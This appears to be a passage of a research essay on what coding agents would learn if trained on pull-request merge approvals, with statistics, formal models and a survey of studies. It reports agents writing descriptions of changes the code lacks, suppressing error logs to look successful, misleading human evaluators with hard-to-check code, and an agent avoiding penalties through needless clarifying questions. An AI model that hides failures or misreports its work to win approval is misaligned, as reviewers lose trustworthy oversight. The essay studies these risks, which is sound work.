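| | Short descriptions merged | Long descriptions merged |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Agent B | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Both together | 76 of 100 (76%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |

For each agent, length makes no difference. In the bottom row, short descriptions seem to have a 32-point advantage because most of them come from the agent that does better for other reasons. Pooling the agents can even reverse a real effect. Suppose long descriptions helped, and raised the merge rate to 90% for agent A and 50% for agent B. Projects would then merge 9 of A's 10 pull requests with long descriptions and 45 of B's 90, a total of 54 of 100, compared with 76 of 100 for short descriptions. Someone who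 looked only at the totals would tell both agents to write shorter descriptions, which would lower both merge rates.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Training on verdicts on pull requests from several agents could reward Codex's terse style because Codex's operators merge their own work, even if no reviewer preferred that style.

The null result within agents covers only performance fixes, and failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that none exists. Each agent's style also varies little, so the data can't show what would happen if Copilot wrote like Codex.

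### The project's history with agents

Among the factors Qi and colleagues measured, a project's history with agents predicted acceptance best. Projects accepted 37% of fixes from an agent that had never opened a pull request there, and 31% from one that had opened some but had none merged. The rate rose to 51% after one to four merges, 58% after five to nineteen, and 70% after twenty or more.

Acceptance varied even more with a project's record with all agents, counting only decisions made before the fix arrived. It was 33% in projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a related pattern for security work, with an odds ratio of 10.13 for the requester's earlier success rate.

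Two of Copilot's fixes had similar descriptions but different outcomes. The descriptions had 477 and 480 words, and each had seven headings and 15 bullet points. One fix went to a personal portfolio site whose owner had merged seven of eight other closed agent pull requests, and the owner merged it within 18 minutes. The other went to a game engine whose maintainers had merged two of 14, and it closed after a week without a comment. The fixes made different changes, so the pair is only an illustration.

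Earlier merges may predict acceptance partly because maintainers have come to trust the agent. But a project that welcomes agents will both accumulate merges and keep merging, even if its maintainers learn nothing about the agent's quality. For Codex, the record also partly reflects how often operators merge their own work. Copilot's fixes are a better test because someone else has to merge them. Qi and colleagues compared 41 Copilot fixes that maintainers had merged without comment with 70 that had been closed without comment. The descriptions were equally long, but the merged fixes came from projects with higher merge rates for agents (0.77 against 0.45) and more earlier Copilot merges (13 against 1.5). A project's history therefore predicts acceptance even without self-merging, though the comparison can't separate trust in Copilot from a general policy on agents.

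The receiving project also seems to matter more for agents than for people. Russo compared pull requests by agents and by people in 280 repositories, and separated the variation in waiting times between repositories from the variation within them. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18), and rejections showed the same pattern. If a company trains an agent on merges pooled across projects, a good part of the training signal will reflect which projects people used the agent on.

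### The shape of the change

Qi and colleagues found one property of the fixes themselves that held up within agents and within repositories. They call it the deleted-line share:

deleted-line share = lines deleted ÷ (lines added + lines deleted)

Deleted lines made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (0.26) than in rejected ones (0.15). This share is near 0.5 for a fix that rewrites code in place and near 0 for one that only adds code. The difference held for Copilot, Codex and Devin separately, and in 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes. With the agent, the project's history and other features held constant, an increase of ten percentage points in the share was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of acceptance.

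One merged Codex fix replaced a repeated call with a shared one throughout a project, adding 32 lines and deleting 30. A rejected fix of similar size added 48 lines of caching rules and wrappers and deleted nine. Maintainers have good reason to prefer the first kind, since they will have to maintain every added mechanism. The share of changed lines that were deletions had a strong effect on acceptance in projects that decide case by case and no detectable effect in projects that rarely merge agents' work, as one would expect if the effect reflects maintainers' judgment of the code. Nobody has tested whether changing a fix to raise this share would make it more likely to be merged. An agent could also raise the share without improving anything, for instance by rewriting lines that were fine.

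Fixes that came with tests or measurements, which can be real evidence that a fix works, had no such advantage. Projects accepted 51% of fixes that came with a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those without any test change, a difference that could be due to chance. Rejected fixes reported a measurement slightly more often than merged ones, but that difference disappeared after controlling for the agent. Nachuma and Zibran, who looked at all kinds of task, likewise found that adding tests had no independent effect on acceptance. An agent that optimized for merge decisions like these would have little reason to supply evidence.

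Qi and colleagues also ran a blind comparison of 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. They asked a judge which fix in each pair it would merge. The judge chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, while guessing would get about 20 right. Always picking the fix with the higher share of deleted lines would have been right in 24.

The judge was a Claude Opus language model, so the result does not show what human reviewers noticed. Some of these public pull requests may have been in the model's training data, and the merged fixes may have looked cleaner because their authors had already revised them in response to review. Still, the result suggests that the title, description and code contain information about the outcome that simple counts miss. The judge rated 14 of the rejected descriptions as overclaiming, against seven of the merged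 ones, which hints that a description's content could matter even if its length does not. But the judge read excerpts and did not run any code, so it was predicting whether a fix would be approved rather than whether it was correct.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), examines overclaiming. They scored 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev on whether the description's length suits the size of the change (weight 0.3), whether the kinds of file it mentions appear in the diff (0.4), and whether its wording fits the type of task (0.3). They counted a total below 0.61 out of 1 as a serious description mismatch and found 406 such pull requests (1.7%).

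Annotators then classified the faults in 432 descriptions that they had judged wholly or partly misaligned. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was "phantom changes", Gong and colleagues' term for described changes that the diff doesn't contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of generic or placeholder text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch between description and code, and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers seem to notice the mismatch and reject the change. If agents were getting bad work approved by overstating what they had done, the acceptance rate for mismatched pull requests would probably not be so much lower.

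Copilot accounts for much of the gap. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only eight of those. Without Copilot, projects accepted 107 of 172 mismatched pull requests, or 62%, compared with about 82.5% of the matching ones, which reduces the gap from 52 percentage points to about 20. Projects accepted 62.5% of Codex's mismatched pull requests and 87.2% of its matching ones. Cursor, Devin and Claude Code showed no significant difference, but they had only 44 mismatched cases in total. Gong and colleagues still found an association between mismatch and lower acceptance after adjusting for the agent, the task and the size of the change, so Copilot does not explain the whole gap.

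Many of Copilot's cases may have been unfinished jobs. Phantom changes made up 74% of its classified mismatches, and Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers can reject a pull request that contains no code without detecting any deception.

The study is therefore evidence against the idea that reviewers believe whatever they read in a description, but it provides much less evidence about subtle errors. Its score compares a description with the size of the change and the types of file, not with what the code does, and it missed nearly half of the mismatches that human annotators found. It would not flag a description that wrongly says an edge case works if the diff touched the right files. Qi and colleagues found undisclosed changes in behavior in merged fixes, which shows that such errors do get through review.

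## How learning from approval can reward presentation over correctness

Merge records show which features correlate with approval, but not what an agent would learn if a company trained it on those approvals. A small model helps by comparing what an agent gains from making its changes more correct with what it gains from making them look better.

### The approval formula

Let q be the share of an agent's changes that are correct. The hit rate, a1, is the probability that reviewers approve a correct change, and the false approval rate, a0, is the probability that they approve an incorrect one. The overall approval rate is

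A = q·a1 + (1 − q)·a0

A small increase in q raises A by a1 − a0 times as much. This difference, the gate's discrimination, determines how much more approval the agent gets for being correct more often. Better presentation does not change q, but it raises A by q·Δa1 + (1 − q)·Δa0, where Δa1 and Δa0 are the increases in the two approval rates.

The table uses invented numbers to compare the two.

| | q | a1 | a0 | Approval rate | Correct share of approved changes |
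|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 60% | 80% |
| More correct changes | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 62.5% | 83% |
| More polish | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 69% | 74% |

Getting five more changes right in every hundred raises approval by 2.5 points, while the polish raises it by 9. To gain 9 points through correctness alone, the agent would have to raise q from 0.60 to 0.78. With the polish, the project accepts 18 incorrect changes in every hundred submitted instead of 12. The polish also lowers discrimination from 0.50 to 0.40, so the next five-point improvement in correctness would add only 2 points of approval.

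The example assumes that polish raises the approval rate more for incorrect changes than for correct ones. That seems plausible, since the rate for correct changes starts higher and has less room to rise, but it can't be confirmed from the merge records. Even without this assumption, the share of approved changes that are correct can fall. It falls whenever the approval rate for incorrect changes (a0) grows by a larger proportion than the rate for correct changes (a1). Because a0 starts lower, adding five points to both rates would still reduce the share from 80% to about 78%.

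### Gradient updates

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the training objective as the average reward over a sample of the model's outputs. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, that average is A, the fraction of outputs approved. Training therefore favors anything that raises A. How quickly a habit becomes more common also depends on how much the agent's attempts differ.

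Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an equation for this. They define a trait as any measurable property of an output, such as whether a description contains a speed-up figure. For traits that anyone can read off the output, the change in the average level T after one update is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an output, and ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one. This is part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. A trait spreads if training makes the outputs that have it more likely, whether or not the trait caused the reward. If every output has the trait, or none does, the covariance is zero and the average amount of the trait stays the same.

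A model can learn to follow wrong suggestions even when the reward is entirely accurate. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and put a suggested answer in each question. In a later test, some of the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion. This happened in one of three training runs when the training suggestions were right 50% of the time, and in two of three at both 75% and 90%. At 10% and 25%, the effect stayed near zero.

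For a coding agent, the relevant variation is among attempts at the same task, because an update can change how the agent handles a task but not which tasks people assign to it. Suppose the agent always solves 55% of its tasks, never solves 35%, and solves the remaining 10% half the time, which again makes q equal to 0.60. Suppose it also polishes half of its descriptions at random. For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance with approval is the trait's variance times its effect on approval:

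polish: 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0225

correctness: 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 0.011

(0.45 is the average discrimination for polished and plain changes.) Correctness affects any single verdict five times as much as polish does, but the first updates push about twice as hard toward polish because the agent can vary its polish on every task and its correctness on only a few. If the agent had a 60% chance of success on every task, the push toward correctness would be about five times as strong as the push toward polish. The danger of rewarding polish over correctness is therefore greatest when most tasks are either easy for the agent or too hard for it.

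This calculation assumes small updates that raise an attempt's probability in proportion to its reward. It also leaves out how habits transfer between tasks. That transfer probably favors polish, because the same confident paragraph suits almost any code change.

Pull requests also fit poorly with the training method that Soubki and colleagues used. The method compares several attempts at the same task (eight per question in their arithmetic experiment) and makes no update when all of them earn the same reward, but a project usually judges only one pull request per task. A company could compare verdicts across tasks instead, but differences between tasks and projects would add noise. Jackson and colleagues get far more frequent feedback from Cursor's users, yet they still call their objective noisy and need large batches to see progress. Alternatively, the company could train a second model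 to predict verdicts and use it to score as many attempts as it likes.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

A company can also use such a scoring model without retraining the agent. The agent writes several candidate changes, the model scores them, and the agent submits the one with the highest score. With the numbers above, a perfect predictor of approval would work well, because it would rank even a plain correct change (80% approval) above a polished incorrect one (45%). A predictor that detected polish but not correctness would work much less well. Given four candidates, it would find a polished one 94% of the time and raise approval to about 68%, but the share of correct changes would not increase.

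Real scoring models probably fall in between. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained several such models on records of people working with the coding agent OpenHands. They split the records into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished. Only 6% of the segments could be linked to a merged or unmerged pull request. These merge labels were also rough, since several conversations may feed one pull request and users may fix or revert the agent's code before merging.

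Wang and colleagues then had the models pick one of eight attempts at each of 148 benchmark tasks, using unit tests to check which attempts were correct. Picking at random gave a correct attempt 57.9% of the time. A model trained to predict merges did no better, at 57.1%. A model trained to predict both merges and 24 features of the interaction, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user, reached 72.1%, although it was worse at predicting merges. The first model therefore seems to have learned little about which code works from merge labels for about 8,200 segments. More labels might help, and both models saw some benchmark runs in training.

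A scoring model that doesn't run the code may rely on what the agent writes about its own work. *R2E-Gym* (2025) describes one that judged fixes from the proposed code and a record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. When it wrongly accepted a fix to the mathematics library SymPy, it gave the most weight to the agent's statements that the fix worked and handled the edge cases, though such weights only hint at what drove a decision. The record, including the agent's commentary, was still useful overall. With 26 candidates per task, the model's picks solved 42.8% of the tasks when it had the code and the record, and 37.6% when it had only the code. An agent's remarks can be good evidence, but they become worse evidence once the agent is rewarded for sounding successful.

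Searching more candidates makes a flaw in the score more harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through an example with five possible outputs. The score ranks most of them sensibly but gives its highest marks to two rare, poor ones.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
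| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A single random output has an average quality of 0.31. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight raises this to 0.68, mostly because output c appears more often. With a hundred candidates, d or e nearly always appears and gets the highest score, and quality falls to 0.29, below the single-output average. If the score is instead too high for the common output a, quality declines from the start as candidates are added. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that quality can also improve steadily, or decline early and then recover. The method can therefore work with an imperfect score, but a company that tests it with four candidates learns little about how it will perform with a hundred.

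### Notes on past merges

An agent that keeps notes can change its behavior in one step, because a single note can affect every later description. Wahi reports a similarly sudden change in a system that repeatedly revised its own written instructions and used a language model as the judge. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate for how well the system's rationales matched the judge's expectations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

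People can at least read such a note, unlike a change to a model's weights. But a note is usually based on only a few reviews. At a 60% approval rate, five pull requests in a row with a feature that doesn't affect approval will all be merged about 8% of the time, so an agent that records every such streak will collect some useless rules. It may also keep them indefinitely, because once it includes the feature every time, it can't see how reviewers respond without it.

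### Evaluators who see part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *When Your AIs Deceive You* how training can push an agent toward behavior that misleads its evaluators. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of attempts and the agent trains on a reward inferred from their choices. In their model, the agent sees everything that happens, while the evaluator sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest.

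In one example, an agent has to install Nvidia's graphics drivers and then CUDA, software for running general programs on graphics chips. The evaluator reads a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the log shows an error, unless the agent's command includes an instruction to discard error messages. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the agent never tried to install it, or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. If the evaluator thinks a hidden failure is unlikely, this log looks better than one with an error, and the agent learns through training to hide errors.

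Lang and colleagues say an agent shows deceptive inflation if, on average, evaluators overestimate its work by more than they overestimate a reference agent's, and its work also looks better overall. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

The other example involves installing NumPy, a numerical library for Python. A successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default, but the agent can switch on detailed output, which the evaluator would rather not read. If the evaluator doubts that a silent log means success, the agent learns to produce the long log. This is called overjustification, in which evaluators underestimate the agent's work less but the work is worse by their own standards. In a simulation, the agent produced the long log when the evaluator, after seeing a silent log, put the chance of success at 10%. When the evaluator put it at 90%, the agent skipped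 the NumPy installation altogether.

They prove that an agent that is optimal by appearances but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with an agent that is optimal in truth but not by appearances. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that evaluators favor whichever attempt seems better (more reliably when the gap is larger), and that evaluators don't know how the agent behaves in general. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and training that fully optimizes the agent, so it suggests which way training pushes a real agent but not how far.

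In the approval formula, hiding a failed test raises a0. Overjustification may raise a1, but it takes up reviewers' time or displaces other work the agent could have done. The theory understates the problem with pull requests because Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the system. This assumption leaves out an agent that writes its own account of what it did.

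### Effort goes where the measurement is

So far, polish has taken no time or computation away from debugging. If it does, q may fall as well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem in people. A worker divides effort between tasks, and an employer can pay only for what it measures. The paper's examples include teachers paid by test scores, who may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test.

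Suppose the employer can measure the first task accurately and the second not at all. If the worker does some of both, the best rate of pay for the first task is

α = B1 − B2·(C12/C22)

B1 and B2 are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms come from the worker's cost of effort, and their ratio is how much effort the worker takes from the second task for each unit added to the first. If extra effort on the second task is worth four times as much, and the worker takes a quarter of a unit from it for each unit added to the first, the best rate is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a home contractor whose work is worthless without attention to detail, which can't be measured. In this case a fixed wage is better than any bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

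Their result depends on two assumptions that need checking for a coding agent. The first is that the worker will do some useful work without a bonus, which is reasonable for an agent already trained on tasks with tests. The second is that effort on one task draws effort away from the other. When the tasks support each other, C12 is negative and the best bonus goes up. For example, writing a test that fails on the old code improves the pull request's presentation and may also reveal a mistake. Approval also partly measures correctness, so the case for offering no bonus is weaker for a coding agent than for the contractor.

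In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt this model to AI. They let λ be the extent to which an agent's behavior follows the evaluation rather than the designers' priorities. If the designers give a quality the weight w and the evaluation gives it the weight r, the agent acts as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation misses a quality, r is 0 and the weight falls to (1 − λ)w. Suppose λ is 0.5, the designers weight edge cases at 1 and polish at 0.2, and reviewers weight polish at 1 and never check edge cases. The agent then acts as if the weight of polish were 0.6, three times what the designers gave it, and the weight of edge cases were 0.5, half what the designers gave them.

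Wang and Huang describe the resulting neglect of unmeasured qualities as inevitable. That conclusion follows from their assumptions, which include a fixed budget of effort and an evaluation that misses some qualities. But the size of the distortion depends on λ and the weights, which for merge verdicts would have to be estimated from data.

### When the pressure is weak or strong

Current models already write fluently, so their presentation may have little room to improve. If 98% of an agent's descriptions are polished, the push toward more polish in the earlier example shrinks to about 0.002, compared with 0.010 for correctness, and training would mostly improve the code. But reviewers would still approve 45% of the polished incorrect changes. Training could also still reinforce other traits that win approval, such as a new kind of reassuring evidence that the agent has only begun to produce.

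Varied training may teach a model a more general habit than using a particular phrase or format. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy model to hypothesize that more diverse training makes a model more likely to learn to reason about what earns reward. If this holds for pull requests, training across thousands of projects could teach an agent to work out what each reviewer wants, which is useful when reviewers want correct code and harmful when something else satisfies them.

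Reviewers can adapt too. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between appearance and reality would vanish if evaluators knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from what they saw. Real reviewers could get closer to this by learning that an agent's confident explanations accompany wrong changes as often as right ones, and then ignoring those explanations. But they would need to find out which approved changes were wrong, and a new version of the agent might be released before they had done so. Blanket suspicion also has a drawback, as in the NumPy example, where it led the agent to produce a longer log.

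Presentation may have only a small effect on approval. In the example with few uncertain tasks, polish initially increases faster than correctness only if it raises both approval rates by more than about five points. Agents' merge records are consistent with much smaller effects, at least for length and formatting. If the effect is that small, training would mostly reinforce correctness, though polish would still spread if nothing penalized it.

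Honest descriptions could even help reviewers separate correct changes from incorrect ones. Suppose clear explanations and stated limitations raise the approval rate for correct changes (a1) from 0.80 to 0.88 and lower the rate for incorrect changes (a0) from 0.30 to 0.20. Approved changes are then correct 87% of the time instead of 80%, and each improvement in correctness raises approval more, because discrimination has risen to 0.68. But the agent's overall approval rate rises only from 60% to 60.8%. On hard tasks, where only 30% of its changes are correct, the same honesty lowers approval from 45% to about 40%. An agent that learned separately from easy and hard tasks could become candid on easy tasks and vague on hard ones.

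Whether honesty lasts therefore depends on checking. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) includes a minimal model of an agent that earns a bonus for claiming success. If someone verifies the outcome, the claim matches it. If nobody does, the agent's best policy is to claim success every time, however small the bonus. With occasional checks, a false claim pays as long as

(1 − v)·g > v·c

where v is the chance of a check, g the gain from an unchecked claim and c the loss from being caught. If reviewers check one claim in ten, getting caught has to cost more than nine times what the claim gains.

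Many verdicts also have little to do with the code change, as Peralta and colleagues found for rejections. If half of all verdicts were unrelated to the change, the rewards for correctness and for polish would both halve. Their ratio would stay the same, but an agent would need about four times as many verdicts to learn to pursue either one.

### What an agent would have to observe

To learn that a feature wins approval, an agent or the company training it has to see the feature, the verdict and enough cases without the feature. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two approval rates, p1 and p2, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

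n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] ÷ (p1 − p2)²

Learning can start before a difference is statistically significant, so these numbers indicate only how clear the signal is. The differences in the first three rows are invented, and those in the last two are associations that Qi and colleagues found in performance fixes, treated here as causal.

| Factor | What has to be visible besides the verdict | Approval rates compared | Verdicts per group |
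|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Correct and incorrect attempts at similar tasks | 30% and 80% | 12 |
| Polished description | The description | 60% and 69% | 440 |
| Slightly better wording | The description | 60% and 62% | 9,300 |
| Ten points more deleted lines | The diff | 60% and 66% | 1,000 |
| Track record of 20 or more merges | The agent's history in the repository | 37% and 70% | 32 |

An agent needs fewer reviewer verdicts to learn that correct changes win approval than to learn any other way of winning it, which is the best argument for training on verdicts. But the agent also has to produce correct changes, and on tasks beyond its ability it never does, so it never sees how they are rewarded.

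A track record is strongly associated with approval, but training that scores each pull request separately can't teach an agent to build one, because the benefit comes with later pull requests. The reward would also have to count those later merges, and it might then favor starting with a run of trivial, safe changes.

Only a company that pools verdicts could detect small effects of wording. The 4,970 Copilot pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, split evenly, would be enough to detect a difference as small as about four points. By comparison, Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day. An agent learning one maintainer's taste from 50 verdicts could reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more, and it would need to know in advance who would review the change.

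## Evidence that models learn to please the people or systems that grade them

The most direct way to test these predictions would be to train a coding agent on real merge decisions and then measure separately whether its changes were correct. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The available evidence comes from studies and product reports on setups that each resemble an approval gate in some respects. The closest is an experiment in which people judged whether programs worked.

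### People judging programs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two language models with reinforcement learning and had people judge their output before and after the training. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than today's coding agents. One wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic puzzles from the APPS dataset, which had an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its puzzle. The other model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice.

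Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people checked programs. In a pilot study, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests per program and relied on those, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49). For question answering, they used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. A separate run used one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the replies of two models.

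Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own test cases. Another 35 people, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes for each question about a passage. They earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
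|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. For programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. Approving a correct program lowers the error rate, while approving an incorrect one raises it, so if the share of correct programs stayed the same, practically all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs. In the approval formula, a0 rose and a1 hardly changed.

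The evaluators saw a problem and a program but no description, so the model could only have gained their approval through the code. After training, its wrong programs often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and it made fewer of the out-of-range errors that evaluators looked for first. On one problem, its program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

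As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same models on true correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed all its tests. They repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had when the reward imitated human judgment. People evaluating the programs also became more confident and better calibrated. Most of the rise in false approvals therefore came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. For programming, though, the two rewards differed only in how many tests a program had to pass, so the result applies to thin test suites as much as to human reviewers.

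### What later work changed

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind the study and found serious problems, mainly in the question-answering half. The training code cut each passage to a fraction of its length, and they estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models never saw the passage at all. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and the reward model can't check whether it has, so the main thing training can improve is how convincing the model's argument is.

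When Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, supplied the full passages and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but again cut its passages short and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result seems to have depended on both the missing text and other details of the setup. They did this only for the reward model trained on general preferences, and they did not repeat the human evaluation.

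A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common in reinforcement learning, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is somewhat persuasive for an approval gate, because a reviewer who reads the description and skims the diff is in much the same position. Shortening the passages for the model being trained is harder to defend, because no company would knowingly train an agent that can't see the code it has to change.

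The programming result has held up better. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit and were cut off at the end, and a cap on answer length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues write in the forum version that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming effect, though they checked that half only briefly. There were also only ten evaluators. Nine made more errors after training, and the increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The direction of the effect is believable, but its size in a properly built training run could be much smaller than 18 points.

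Newer experiments have replaced the human evaluators with language models, so they are relevant wherever an automated reviewer can approve changes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers rewarded a model according to an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions to reasoning problems. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off. When the researchers kept training long past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept climbing, a failure that a shorter run would have missed. The solutions also became formulaic and drifted from the task. The model had apparently found ways to exploit the evaluator's tendency to say yes. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, which agrees with the control that Wen and colleagues ran.

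*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested how much the mistakes of different AI judges overlap. Without a reference solution, three judges from two model families each accepted between 26% and 60% of a set of wrong programs. All three accepted 16.4% of them, 2.4 times the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. After a model had trained against such a judge, a larger judge from the same family still accepted 77% of the errors that the training had produced. Adding a second reviewer therefore helps less than it seems to when both judge by plausibility.

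### Training on what users keep

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. They consider this already shown in products that optimize for the reactions of users rather than paid annotators. A merge decision is closer to a user's reaction than to an annotator's, because the person making it usually wants the work done.

Cursor has trained two products on such reactions. For its autocomplete model, Jackson and colleagues explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

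0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the gain came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

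This was intended for autocomplete because bad suggestions are distracting. A merge rate can rise in the same way if an agent stops opening pull requests for difficult tasks, but the project then gets less work from the agent.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, also learned to avoid penalties in ways Cursor did not intend, through the broken tool calls and needless clarifying questions described earlier. Cursor fixed the broken calls by counting them as negative examples. The questions were harder to fix because an agent should ask when a request is ambiguous. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became worse than editing, and the share of responses containing edits would have kept dropping steeply. They changed the reward to stabilize that share.

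Both tricks exploited the way Cursor converted users' behavior into a number, and neither required Composer to fool a user. A company that trains on merges will have to make similar conversions. For example, it will have to decide what to do with pull requests that nobody merges or rejects. If it leaves them out of the data, an agent isn't penalized for a bad change that is so long or confusing that reviewers ignore it.

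Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test. With training on user responses, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Lasting edits are better evidence than a click on "accept", since people tend to remove code that causes trouble. But lasting edits and follow-ups still measure how users react, and at the time Composer typically got its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that surfaced a month later would not count against it. Cursor runs each new version through coding tests before release to catch serious regressions, but it published no correctness scores alongside the A/B results.

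Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, but they say this holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". They also concede that live training offers more to exploit, from data collection to the reward logic. Their example of the clarifying questions does not fit the argument well. Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and a user who gets a polite question has little reason to complain and may even take it as a sign of care.

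Wang and colleagues, whose scoring models appeared in the previous section, also ran the experiment closest to training on merges. They fine-tuned an open-weight coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, to imitate 3,673 pieces of work by the OpenHands agent, choosing only those in which every line the agent contributed was still in the final merged diff. They then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects in which tests determine whether a fix works.

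| Work used for fine-tuning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Chosen at random | 46.2% |
| Chosen by a scoring model | 47.8% |
| Code that survived in full | 50.4% |

Imitating a random selection of real work did not help, so people's choices about which code to keep seem to have carried some information about correctness. This is the best experimental evidence in favor of learning from approval, but it is modest. The improvement was 19 tasks out of 500, and part of it could be chance. More importantly, the model was trained once to imitate good examples and never had the chance to learn by trial and error what people would accept. The harm in the reasoning experiment appeared only after long optimization against the same evaluator.

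Passing tests is also less closely related to getting merged than the result might suggest. When Wang and colleagues trained a scoring model only on benchmark runs, it predicted merges no better than chance (0.48, where random guessing scores 0.5). Benchmark runs differ from users' conversations in other ways, so this doesn't mean correctness is irrelevant to reviewers.

### Whether a model follows the grader or the user

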